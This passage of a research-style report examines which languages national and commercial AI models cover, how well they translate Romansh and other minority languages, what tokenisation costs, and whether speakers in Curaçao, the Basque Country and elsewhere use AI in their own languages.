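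Legal status isn't always enough to get a language included, however. Taiwan has recognised the languages of all its established ethnic groups as national languages since 2019, including Hakka and 16 Indigenous languages. Its TAIDE model still began with Mandarin and English. The developers have announced work on Taiwanese Hokkien and Hakka, but the Indigenous languages have much less text to train on.

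### Text and spelling

Khanna and Li provide the broadest evidence on where that text is. They scored digital presence using 159 billion web pages, 64 million Wikipedia articles, 474,000 entries in language archives, and about 560,000 datasets and models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The "Invisible Giants", which scored high on vitality but low on digital presence, made up 27% of the languages, and 6% had the opposite profile. Another 33% scored high on both measures, and 36% scored low on both.

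On Khanna and Li's map, languages in most of Africa have less digital presence than their vitality would suggest, and those in much of Europe have more. They attribute the European advantage largely to long-term investment by institutions. Basque, for example, is easier to add to a model than many African languages with more speakers, partly because schools, broadcasters and parliaments have been producing Basque text for decades.

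The regional pattern is more reliable than the exact shares. Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median, but they place 60% of languages above the median for vitality, when at most half can be. The four shares also add up to 102%. As they acknowledge, public web pages leave out private messages, so people may write a language much more than the scores suggest.

Developers also need text consistent enough for a model to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment paper on Southeast Asia points out that many of the region's languages have no standard that all speakers accept, and that people often mix several languages in one sentence. Schools rarely teach these languages, so little consistent writing exists. But Indonesia's curriculum in the early 2000s required Javanese and Sundanese as local subjects, with their own teaching materials, and the two languages were also the first regional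 languages in Sahabat-AI.

A single written standard makes a language easier to include, but developers can manage without one. The Romansh examples for Apertus cover Rumantsch Grischun, a common standard that linguists created in 1982, and five regional written forms that people still use. That was possible because each variety already had dictionaries and translated texts. Gondi, in central India, is a harder case because its speakers live in several states and write it in different scripts. The developers of Adi Vaani had to choose one regional form to start with.

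### Money and votes

Much of the money goes into collecting text, often long before anyone trains a model. According to Kayser-Bril, Lithuania invests almost €10 million a year in dictionaries, text collections and similar resources, and Estonia close to €1 million. Slovakia has spent about €30,000 a year on its national collection of texts since 2002. Speakers of minority languages who have no government of their own usually have to find such money elsewhere.

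Training can be the cheaper part. The Hong Kong company Votee told Gordon that it trained its Cantonese model for around US$250,000. But Cantonese has around 80 million speakers, and Votee can sell to schools, hospitals and the police. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, admitted to Gordon that his team didn't know how to make a business case even for Sahabat-AI, whose main language is Indonesian. The commercial case for adding a language with 50,000 speakers would be weaker still, so somebody would have to pay for it as a public service.

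Governments are more likely to fund work on a language if its speakers have political influence. Spain's minority government relied on Catalan and Basque parties in parliament when it launched its language plan in 2022, which supports Kayser-Bril's suggestion that regional politics affected the choice of languages. Asturian speakers had no comparable party in the national parliament.

### India's 22 languages and 1,369 mother tongues

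India's census publishes unusually detailed language figures. In the 2011 census, the latest with language results, people gave 19,569 different names for their mother tongue. Officials reduced these to 1,369 by merging spellings and variant names. They then grouped the 270 mother tongues with at least 10,000 speakers into 121 languages, of which 22 are scheduled.

BharatGen and Bhashini both started from the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. These are 18% of the 121 languages counted in the census, and the share would be much smaller if the census also counted languages with fewer than 10,000 speakers. The 22 still seem to cover almost everyone, since 96.7% of Indians have one of them as their mother tongue.

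The population figure depends heavily on how the census groups mother tongues. The census counts 528 million people as Hindi speakers, but only 322 million of them named Hindi as their mother tongue. The other 206 million named one that the census groups under Hindi, such as Bhojpuri (51 million), Rajasthani (26 million) or Chhattisgarhi (16 million). Linguists generally regard Bhojpuri as a separate language. These 206 million people are 17% of the population, so without them the scheduled languages cover about 80%. Many of them also know Hindi and could use a Hindi model, but language shift usually proceeds through bilingual people using the dominant language.

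The schedule doesn't follow the number of speakers:

| Language | Speakers in 2011 | In the schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | 25,000 | Yes |
| Bodo | 1.5 million | Yes, since 2003 |
| Gondi | 3.0 million | No |
| Santali | 7.4 million | Yes, since 2003 |
| Bhili | 10.4 million | No |
| Maithili | 13.6 million | Yes, since 2003 |
| Bhojpuri | 51 million | No, counted as Hindi |

Sanskrit is on the list for its religious and literary prestige. Parliament added Bodo by amendment after the government signed a peace agreement with an armed Bodo movement in 2003. The same amendment added Maithili, and the census, which had previously counted it as Hindi, began to list it separately. Bhojpuri speakers have campaigned for the same recognition for decades without success.

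Bhashini has since added languages outside the schedule. By 2025 the Indian government said Bhashini supported more than 35 languages, though not with every service. Adi Vaani's departure from the schedule was more deliberate. Only Santali is scheduled among its first four languages, which together have about 22 million speakers, and its developers planned to add Kui and Garo next. Adi Vaani chiefly includes unscheduled languages because its sponsor, the Ministry of Tribal Affairs, is responsible for tribal communities whatever language they speak. Bhojpuri speakers have no equivalent ministry, since most of them are officially classed as Hindi speakers.

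### Do these projects reach languages that companies ignore?

Supporters of sovereign models argue that large companies have little reason to serve small languages, so the work needs public money. The Romansh, Northern Sámi and Gondi projects support this argument. None of these languages would bring a company much revenue, and in each case a public institution paid for at least part of the work. The regional projects in Spain also put far more effort into Basque or Galician than a global company is likely to.

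But companies have often included a language before national or regional projects did. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Multilingual BERT, an early Google language model, already covered Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau in 2019. Google's translation service added Bhojpuri, Quechua, Aymara and Guarani in 2022, and Balinese, three Batak languages and Northern Sámi in 2024. Latam-GPT appeared in 2026 without any Indigenous language, although Quechua alone has several million speakers. A translation service does less than a chatbot, and inclusion does not show how well Google's software handles a language. Still, commercial neglect does not fully explain which languages national projects cover.

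Google chose the languages for Multilingual BERT by the size of their Wikipedias, so Minangkabau was included because volunteers had written enough articles in it. Sahabat-AI leaves out Minangkabau and Madurese, although each is spoken at home by more Indonesians than Balinese is. Neither method selects languages by how many people need them. However, volunteers can expand a Wikipedia themselves, while usually only a parliament can change a language's official status.

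A second interpretation is that sovereign models reproduce the state's existing ranking of languages. This fits the choices in Nigeria, India and Spain better than an explanation based on speaker numbers or available text. Descriptions of the models also reflect the ranking. IMDA calls Javanese a "regional dialect", and NVIDIA's *gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* describes the first version of Sahabat-AI as a model for Indonesian "and its various dialects". Javanese is a separate language that Indonesian speakers can't understand without learning it.

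The second interpretation is more convincing overall, but a state's ranking can include minority languages. Where a minority has won official status or its own government, as in Wales, Catalonia and the Basque Country, a sovereign project tends to include its language. The ranking can also change. Singapore's government discouraged Chinese dialects and took them off television, but decades later the country's other national model, MERaLiON, which works with speech, covers "some Chinese dialects".

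Projects give unequal attention to the languages they include. The first version of Sahabat-AI had about 448,000 fine-tuning examples in Indonesian, 129,000 in English, 98,000 in Sundanese and 96,000 in Javanese. Indonesian had 58% of the examples and Javanese 12%, although in the 2010 census about 68 million people mainly spoke Javanese at home, compared with 43 million who mainly spoke Indonesian. Later versions added Balinese and Batak, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. In October 2026 GoTo released a model free for commercial use, which again covers Indonesian and four regional languages, according to Yeo (2026) in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*. The country's best-known AI project still excludes nearly 700 Indonesian languages.

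## How well do the models work in minority languages?

A project can include a language and still produce a model that writes it badly. In tests so far, models have understood small languages much better than they have written them. The most detailed evidence comes from Romansh. Newer models understand all its varieties about equally well but still write the smallest one poorly. Results for Basque are better because a regional project added a large amount of Basque text to an existing model.

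### Knowledge tests, overlap scores and speakers

MMLU, the best-known knowledge test for language models, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects. MMLU-ProX, which Weihao Xuan and colleagues published in 2025, is a harder version with the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. If a model does worse in Yoruba than in English, the cause must be the language or a fault in the translated questions. Xuan and colleagues found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages. But the 29 languages don't include Basque, Welsh or Javanese, and a model can choose the right answer in a language without being able to write a sentence in it.

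The six-country study of sovereign models by Chae and colleagues shows that exam scores can miss a large improvement in a model's fluency. Meta's small Llama 3 model answered 47% of a set of Thai exam questions correctly, and Typhoon, a Thai company's adaptation of it, answered 46%. But on a scale from 1 to 5, native speakers rated the fluency of Llama's longer answers 1.0 and Typhoon's 3.0.

Overlap scores do measure writing, usually in translation. ChrF compares a machine's translation with a human's by counting the short runs of characters, one to six long, that the two share. Precision (P) is the share of the machine's runs that also occur in the human version. Recall (R) is the share of the human's runs that the machine reproduced. The usual formula gives recall more weight:

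ChrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

For example, "not" is *betga* in Sutsilvan, the smallest variety of Romansh, and *betg* in the common Romansh standard. If we count only runs of two letters, *betga* contains be, et, tg and ga, while *betg* contains the first three. A machine that writes *betg* in a Sutsilvan text therefore has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4, for a ChrF score of 79. BLEU, an older measure, counts matching words and runs of up to four words, so it would give *betg* no credit. BLEU scores are usually lower than ChrF scores for the same text, and the two can't be compared.

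Both measures penalise a good translation that uses different words from the human one, and they barely penalise some serious errors. Leaving *betg* ("not") out of a long sentence reverses its meaning but hardly changes the score. A newer measure, xCOMET, uses a language model trained to judge translations and is better at detecting differences in meaning. Its developers didn't train it on Romansh, so researchers can use it for translations into German but not into Romansh. Small languages therefore tend to have weaker tests as well as weaker models.

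Speakers are the best judges of whether a text sounds natural, but collecting their judgements is slow and expensive, and few people may be available. Chae and colleagues had only 15 raters for six languages.

### Romansh: good at reading, poor at writing

Speakers of one regional form of Romansh often have trouble understanding another. Officials address all Romansh speakers in a common standard, Rumantsch Grischun, but nobody grew up speaking it, and plans to teach children to read and write in it met strong resistance.

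*Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025) presents a translation test for standard Romansh and its five regional forms. The test is based on the German version of an existing one, which has 998 passages of news, fan fiction, social media posts and YouTube transcripts. Native speakers translated all of these into Romansh. Two linguists from Lia Rumantscha, an organisation that promotes the language, reviewed a sample, and the translators then revised their work.

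The translators could use dictionaries but no AI tools. Without this rule, the test might have rewarded models for writing like other models. The instructions warned translators that the team could recognise machine-assisted translations and might have to commission new ones, as it had before.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, had the highest scores in most varieties:

| Variety | Speakers in 2000 (at least) | ChrF, Romansh to German | ChrF, German to Romansh |
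|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | none native | 75.4 | 66.0 |
| Sursilvan | 18,000 | 72.1 | 58.7 |
| Vallader | 6,500 | 77.7 | 57.2 |
| Puter | 5,500 | 73.5 | 53.8 |
| Surmiran | 3,000 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Sutsilvan | 1,000 | 68.5 | 43.7 |

Scores for German and Romansh text aren't strictly comparable, because spelling and word length affect them, so comparing varieties within each translation direction is more informative. The best and worst varieties differed by 9 points in translation into German and by 22 in translation into Romansh. Among the five regional varieties, those with more speakers always scored higher in translation into Romansh.

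Gemini's Sutsilvan score was low because it mostly wrote something close to Rumantsch Grischun, the official standard. When Vamvas and colleagues compared its "Sutsilvan" output with human translations into each variety, it scored 56.7 against Rumantsch Grischun and only 43.7 against Sutsilvan. The human translation into Rumantsch Grischun scored 47.5 against the Sutsilvan one, so it was closer to Sutsilvan than Gemini's output was.

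Some of the lost points may not reflect errors. The regional forms have firm rules for news and formal prose, but people vary more in how they write social media posts or transcribe speech. A model could write acceptable Sutsilvan that differs from one translator's version. This variation can't explain why Gemini's text looked more like another variety.

### Why writing is harder

Researchers had already found that language models translate out of small languages better than into them. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) suggests three possible reasons.

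Training on related languages may help a model read a minority language more than write it. A model trained on French and Italian can infer the likely meaning of the Romansh words *decisiun* and *protecziun*. To spell them correctly, it must end the first in -siun and the second in -ziun, which it can learn only from Romansh text.

A model can also make more kinds of mistakes in a language with several written forms. "I didn't say that" is *Quei hai jeu buca detg* in Sursilvan, *Quegl ve jou betga getg* in Sutsilvan and *Quai nun haja dit* in Vallader. To understand these sentences, a model only has to recognise that they mean the same thing. Writing is harder because the model has to choose one form and use it consistently, and it was trained on far more text in some forms than in others.

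Models split words in a small language into more tokens than words in a large one, and each token is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model picks the right token 99% of the time. It would write a 20-token sentence without an error 82% of the time, but a 26-token sentence only 77% of the time. An early mistake also makes later ones more likely, because the model continues from what it has already written.

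Vamvas and colleagues think the variation among written forms matters most for Romansh, although they didn't test the three explanations against each other. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate a large amount of German into each Romansh variety. Software that identifies the varieties recognised only 17% of the supposed Sutsilvan texts as Sutsilvan. A Sutsilvan dictionary contained fewer than 60% of the words in those texts, compared with 88.5% of the words in human-written Sutsilvan.

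### How far newer models have closed the gap

The 2026 study also tested two newer Gemini models on half of the original passages. It compared them with a small translation model that the researchers had trained for Romansh. These are the BLEU scores for translation from German:

| Variety | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Small Romansh model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 40.3 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 48.1 |
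| Sursilvan | 28.0 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 44.3 |
| Vallader | 27.3 | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Puter | 22.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 | 44.8 |
| Surmiran | 16.9 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 42.3 |
| Sutsilvan | 10.6 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 40.6 |

The gap in understanding between Romansh varieties has almost closed. For translation into German, Gemini 2.5 Flash's xCOMET scores ranged from 89.8 for Sutsilvan to 93.7 for Rumantsch Grischun, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's ranged only from 93.3 to 94.3. Writing has improved too, most clearly in Puter and Surmiran, but Gemini 3 Pro still scored 28 points lower in Sutsilvan than in Rumantsch Grischun, compared with 30 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since released newer models, which may well do better.

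The small model's results show that the remaining gap isn't due to any special difficulty with Sutsilvan. The researchers started with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta that hadn't learned Romansh. They collected about 140 million words of Romansh from newspapers, websites, schoolbooks and the public broadcaster, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate the text into German for about US$315. They then trained NLLB on the paired texts, along with existing human translations and dictionary entries. Gemini translated only out of Romansh, which it did well, so all the Romansh in the new pairs came from people.

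The opposite method, having Gemini translate German texts into Romansh and training NLLB on the results, failed for the smallest varieties. NLLB scored about 12 for Sutsilvan, compared with 29 after training on human translations and dictionaries alone.

Seventeen native speakers compared translations without knowing where they came from. On average across the varieties, they rated the small model's passages more fluent than Gemini 3 Pro's 63% of the time and less fluent 15% of the time, with the rest ties. They still preferred human translations to the small model's by 53% to 23%. Gemini came closest to the human translators in Rumantsch Grischun and was furthest behind in Sutsilvan.

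Gemini lost by as much as it did partly because raters were told to count words from another variety as errors and to give zero to a passage written entirely in the wrong one. Those rules make sense for judging a Sutsilvan schoolbook, but someone who only wants to understand a letter might be less strict. The raters also agreed much less about accuracy than about fluency.

The small model can only translate, so it can't explain a tax form or help with homework. Gemini is also still better at translating into German. But a public service could have a large model answer in German and the small model translate the answer into Sutsilvan.

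### Do sovereign models beat global ones?

The Swiss model Apertus was trained on more Romansh than most models, and it translates the language better than Meta's Llama 3.3. *Apertus* compares the two on the same Romansh test, using versions with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Apertus scored higher in all six varieties, both into and out of Romansh. Its BLEU score was 28.0 against Llama's 21.6 for translation into Rumantsch Grischun, and 7.6 against 6.2 into Sutsilvan. Even the version of Apertus with 8 billion parameters beat Llama in four of the six varieties when translating into Romansh.

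But Llama is a weak baseline for Romansh. In the 2026 study's preliminary tests, which used the other half of the passages, Apertus averaged 13.7 BLEU for translation into the six varieties, while OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 22.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.6. Apertus improved on what a Romansh speaker could get from a free model run locally, but not on what was available from a commercial service. All three models scored poorly when translating into the smallest varieties.

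Apertus also scored lower than Llama on a group of knowledge tests, averaging 61.8 to Llama's 71.6. On tests of cultural knowledge, including one about Switzerland, it averaged 61.5 to Llama's 69.6. Its developers had accepted some disadvantages on principle. For example, they left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, so they had less data to use than a company that is less careful about permission. In an experiment with the smaller version, they removed fine-tuning data that lacked suitable licences, and the average on six multilingual tests fell from 0.474 to 0.456.

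Chae and colleagues looked at models for larger languages. They put together 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions for each country, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and gave them to ten models from about 2024. GPT-4o did better than the local model in four of the five languages other than English:

| Language | Local or regional model | Its accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
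| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% |

The comparison with GPT-4o is unfair to the Thai and Norwegian models, which were far smaller. Both were adapted from a small Llama 3 model, which is a better comparison, and neither beat it on the questions. Native speakers found the Thai model, Typhoon, much more fluent in Thai than Llama. The Norwegian model came from a Swedish institute and was meant for all the Nordic languages. Native speakers rated its Norwegian 1.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for Llama's.

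The two adapted models had also become less safe. Chae and colleagues tried 750 prompts designed to trick each model into giving harmful answers. About 16% worked on Llama, and two to three times as many worked on the Thai and Nordic models. Retraining a model to improve its language can weaken its safeguards, and a small project may have little money to test them.

Korean is the most favourable case for a local model. Raters scored HyperClovaX's answers 4.5 for fluency and GPT-4o's 4.4, but they thought GPT-4o's answers suited Korean culture slightly better. There were too few raters for differences this small to mean much.

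All of these are national languages with plenty of text. For minority languages, the most encouraging results come from Latxa, a family of models from a research centre at the University of the Basque Country. Its developers continued pretraining Meta's Llama models on Basque, using about 4.2 billion tokens for the first version. In 2024 Julen Etxaniz and colleagues reported that this version rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in command of Basque but did worse in reading comprehension and general knowledge. In 2025 Oscar Sainz and colleagues tested newer versions by having 1,680 participants compare the models' answers. The largest version came close to much bigger commercial models.

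The evidence for Javanese and Sundanese is thinner and comes from developers. Sahabat-AI's developers extended SEA-LION's test suite to both languages and reported that their first version scored higher overall than other open models of about its size. The overall score also included Indonesian, so it is a weak measure of the model's Javanese. The comparison also left out the large commercial models that many Indonesians could use instead.

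A sovereign model is therefore most likely to improve on global ones when the language is small enough for companies to neglect but has enough text to train on. Basque meets both conditions. Norwegian does not meet the first, since GPT-4o was already excellent at it in 2024, and Sutsilvan has barely enough text to train on.

### Does a model need to grow up in the language?

Some researchers think the adapted models do badly because they started out as English ones. For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten people working on language technology for Serbian, who wanted a model trained mainly on Serbian from the start. One of them, a data scientist, said that a multilingual model learns to reproduce English content roughly in Serbian but lacks the cultural and historical context that is missing from its training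 data.

Antonijević Ubois bases the claim that such models perform better on a 2019 study by Antti Virtanen and colleagues, who trained a version of Google's BERT from scratch on Finnish. It beat the multilingual version on tasks such as labelling parts of speech and recognising names. BERT was a small model that analysed text and couldn't hold a conversation, and the multilingual version had to divide its limited capacity among about a hundred languages. The result is sound but poor evidence about today's much larger models, which have room for many languages and learn most of their general knowledge from the biggest languages.

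The shortage of text is a more serious obstacle. One of the Serbian interviewees estimated that the largest available collection held 7 to 9 billion words of Serbian, whereas developers train English models on 3 to 14 trillion. Vamvas and colleagues' collection has about 140 million words of Romansh, at most a fiftieth of the Serbian total. Even if a chatbot trained only on those words had good Romansh grammar, its training would have included very little about medicine, law or computing.

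The data scientist's remark is still right about the language itself. Latxa improved because its developers added Basque text, and the small Romansh model succeeded because it learned from Romansh that people had written. Both projects took a model that others had paid for and trained it on text that the original developers had lacked or neglected, which looks like the best use of a small budget.

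In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) tested how much a project can achieve with very little human text. They had a large open OpenAI model write questions and answers in 54 low-resource languages, including Javanese, Sundanese, Welsh and Māori, and translate English examples into those languages. They then used this material to fine-tune a small IBM model for each language, for less than US$50 each.

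In the 14 languages studied in detail, the average score for translation from English, on a variant of ChrF, rose from 20.0 to 30.7, and the average for translation into English rose from 37.6 to 44.9. Scores on a reading test rose from 42% to 49%, but scores on a version of MMLU rose only from 34% to 35%. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%.

These improvements are large for the price, but the models started from a low level. The small models also learned their grammar and vocabulary almost entirely from another model's output, including its mistakes. If the larger model confuses two varieties, as Gemini did with Romansh, the smaller one will learn the same confusion. Devine and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing languages with enough web text for the larger model to have learned them reasonably well, so their method is least suitable for the languages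 with the least text.

### Why the same answer can cost more

Developers decide how a model will split text into tokens before they train it. They usually have software list the most frequent character sequences in a large sample of text. Common English words each get one token, while a word from a small language may need four or five. AI companies generally charge software developers by the token, so the same answer can cost more in one language than in another.

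Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Languages with their own scripts often needed the most tokens. The difference is modest for Romansh, which uses the Latin alphabet. Vamvas and colleagues published how many tokens they sent to and received from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allowing for the instructions in each request, those totals imply that a text takes roughly 30% more tokens in Romansh than in German. This is partly because Romansh uses more words, 10–15% more in the benchmark's translations.

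Suppose a Swiss canton runs a chatbot that answers a million questions a year. In German, an average question takes 100 tokens and an answer 500. In 2025 Google charged $0.30 per million tokens for text sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and $2.50 per million for text it produced:

| | Tokens in questions | Tokens in answers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100 million | 500 million | $30 + $1,250 = $1,280 |
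| Romansh (30% more) | 130 million | 650 million | $39 + $1,625 = $1,664 |
| A language needing four times as many | 400 million | 2,000 million | $120 + $5,000 = $5,120 |

The canton would pay $384 more for Romansh, which is unlikely to deter it. The choice of model affects the cost more. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10 per million tokens, the German service alone would have cost $5,250. A fourfold difference could still matter to a school or a small company in a poor country, which may have to pay these prices in dollars.

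Extra tokens also slow down answers. Models produce text one token at a time, so an answer that needs 30% more tokens takes about 30% longer to appear. Models can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, and a Romansh document that reaches the limit holds about three-quarters as much content as a German one. People who use a free chatbot don't pay by the token, but they may notice the slower answers.

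Developers can reduce the penalty by including more of a language when they build the list of tokens. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, its example sentence in Gujarati needed 33 tokens, down from 145. But Gujarati has more than 50 million speakers, and a company has less reason to make room for Sutsilvan. A sovereign project that trains its own model from scratch could make that room, but *Apertus* explains that its developers compared several existing lists and adapted one from the French company Mistral. Projects that fine-tune somebody else's model usually keep its list of tokens too, so they can improve the model's Basque or Javanese but not make it cheaper to use.

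## Do speakers use AI in their own language when they can?

Most speakers of minority languages also know a dominant language, so they can choose which one to use with a chatbot. In the studies so far, most have chosen the dominant one, including students who speak another language with their families. They use their own language more when a job or school requires text in it, and perhaps when they discuss local life. Better models would probably increase the use of minority languages, but poor quality can't be the only obstacle, because young Welsh speakers mostly write to each other in English on social media even though their friends can read Welsh.

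### English on Copilot in 2024

The largest study of the languages people use with a chatbot is *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, by Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and Isaac Slaughter of the University of Washington. They sampled conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, taking up to 250 people per country and up to 20 conversations per person. To focus on regular users, they left out anyone with fewer than five conversations. The sample had 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations in 227 countries and territories.

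Software identified the language of each Copilot conversation. Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of users in each country who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. In Europe and the Americas, the share who know English was generally higher, so many people who could have used English chose another language. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was higher than the share of the population who know it.

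Part of this difference comes from who the users were. People who regularly used a chatbot in 2024 were probably better educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. Many were also students. In two-thirds of the countries, most users used Copilot mainly for schoolwork, and this was especially common in poorer countries. A Nigerian pupil with homework in English will probably ask about it in English, even if the chatbot's Yoruba is good.

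Daepp and Slaughter also checked whether people used a language more if models were better at it. They averaged 15 models' scores in each language on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual knowledge test. The averages were 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for those of Africa. Languages with averages below about 65 generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. This was true even of Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, and African languages hardly appeared at all. Above 65, use was higher and generally rose with the score.

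The pattern doesn't establish that people start to trust a model at a score of 65, because the sampling may have produced some of it. A language spoken in a single country could have at most 250 users, even if everyone sampled there used it. If half of the 54,841 users wrote mainly in English, that would be 0.9% of the English total. Spanish, French and Portuguese, which models handle well, are each spoken in many countries. So is Arabic, so the limit doesn't explain why it was so rare.

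Daepp and Slaughter make no claim about causes. Languages with high scores also tend to have well-funded schools and many websites, which could explain both the scores and the use. Models have improved considerably since 2024, especially in smaller languages, and Daepp and Slaughter suggest using those improvements as a natural experiment. If a new model is much better at Swahili but no better at Yoruba, and only Swahili use then rises, model quality is the likely reason.

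### When people don't use AI at all

People can also respond to a bad tool by not using it. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, looked for this in Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in each of 147 countries. They classified a country's dominant language as low-resource if it has little text online. In 2025, 9.9% of people used AI in the countries with low-resource languages, up from 8.5% the year before, compared with 21.3% elsewhere, up from 17.2%.

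Countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer and have worse internet access, which explains most of that gap. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues estimated that 10.0% of people in these countries used AI, compared with 12.1% if their languages had been better resourced. They call this a shortfall of about 20%, dividing the missing 2.1 points by the actual 10.0%. As a share of the predicted 12.1%, the shortfall is about 17%.

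The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points, so the effect of language could be tiny or almost twice the main estimate. Misra and colleagues tried four statistical methods, and two gave intervals that just included zero. They found that the gap did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, but one year is a short time to look for a change.

The study's classification of countries is also rough. French is the official language of both Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, but the study puts Benin in the high-resource group and Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource one. Most people in Benin speak Fon or another African language at home. Mistakes like this would usually hide some of the effect, and other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates. But the study didn't adjust for literacy or years of schooling, which could make the effect of language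 look bigger than it is.

AI tools that work badly in people's own language can push them towards a dominant language only if they already know it well enough to use it instead. A Malawian farmer who knows little English and gives up on a chatbot because its Chichewa is poor misses out on its help, but has no new reason to speak English.

### Four languages in Curaçao and Aruba

People on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba commonly speak Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, spelled Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. Researchers often write "Papiamentu/o" for both. The Creole was the main home language of 78.8% of people in Curaçao's 2023 census. Secondary schools teach in Dutch, and universities use a good deal of English.

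In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students there talk to a chatbot about their studies and then about local food and traditions, for five minutes each. The chatbot always opened in English, but the students knew they could answer in any language and switch at any time. The researchers instructed it to reply in the language of the student's latest message.

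In the accompanying survey, 74% of the students named Papiamentu/o as their usual language with family and 83% with friends. For university, 60% named Dutch. English was the most common answer only for AI, at 67%. Their messages fitted these answers:

| Average share of a student's messages | Talking about university | Talking about local culture |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch or English, all 42 students | 78% | 67% |
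| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, all 42 students | 15% | 24% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, 18 students using GPT-5.5 | 3% | 22% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, 24 students using Llama 4 | 24% | 25% |

The rise from 15% to 24% in the whole group was small enough to be due to chance. It was statistically significant only among students who used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the figure hardly changed among those who used Meta's Llama 4. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 encouraged students to use Papiamentu/o, because each student used whichever model was available at that session rather than one assigned at random. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start.

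The effect of the topic is also uncertain, because every student talked about university before culture. By the second conversation, some may have discovered that the chatbot could answer in Papiamentu/o. In a comparison group of 20 international medical students in Curaçao, all using GPT, English also fell, from 99% of messages about university to 87% of those about culture, replaced by languages such as Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. They had the conversations in the same order, so their results can't separate the effect of topic from that of order either.

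The English opening probably led some students to answer in English. Bush and colleagues think the most important follow-up is to vary the opening language. 64 people started the study and a third of them dropped out, so the sample was small and may be unrepresentative.

Students who said they were more familiar with AI changed languages less often. Each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale went with about 1.3 fewer changes across the two conversations. A student who wrote only in Papiamentu/o would also have made no changes, but English dominated both conversations, so experienced users were probably staying in English. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users have learned that English gets better results. They may also just be used to English.

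The chatbot sometimes made it harder to use Papiamentu. When one student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, it replied in Spanish, and the student told it in English to speak Papiamentu.

Even so, the survey gives some reason to doubt that using English with AI soon changes the language people speak at home. Most of these students use AI every day, and most still speak Papiamentu/o with their families and friends. However, they haven't yet had to choose which language to raise children in.

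### Basque speakers who need Basque text

*When minoritized languages encounter MT* (Aranberri and Iñurrieta, 2024), a survey in the Basque Country, found much heavier use of a minority language, with 72% of its 1,143 respondents using machine translation for Basque. The survey reached people through a university, a translators' association, messaging groups and other channels. Its respondents were far from typical, since 77% had an advanced command of Basque and 36% worked or studied in a language-related field.

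People with good Basque don't often need help to read it, and understanding Basque was the least common reason for using the software. Most (78%) used it to produce Basque text. They used it most at work, and people outside the language professions also used it for homework. The Basque Country's language laws and schools create a steady need for written Basque, whichever language people prefer to write in.

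High uptake of a Basque tool can mean that people are writing less Basque themselves. An official who drafts a notice in Spanish and has software translate it into Basque counts as a user of a Basque tool. Aranberri and Iñurrieta calculate that if a document had to exist in both languages, about 68% of people in the Basque Autonomous Community would probably write it in Spanish first. They add the 37.6% who don't know Basque, the 19% who can't express themselves fully in it and the 12% who speak it but prefer Spanish. This is an inference from population figures and doesn't measure what people do.

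The respondents were fairly optimistic about better translation. While 31% agreed that it would lead people to write less in Basque and translate from a major language instead, 69% disagreed, and 77% expected it to give them access to more texts in Basque. The 31% and the 77% could both be right, because the amount of Basque text can grow while the share originally written in Basque falls.

Chatbot conversations are different because the law rarely requires people to hold them in Basque. Earlier studies that Aranberri and Iñurrieta cite found that people often chose Spanish or French versions of digital services even when Basque ones existed, mainly because the larger languages had better technology.

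### Catalan phones and Welsh group chats

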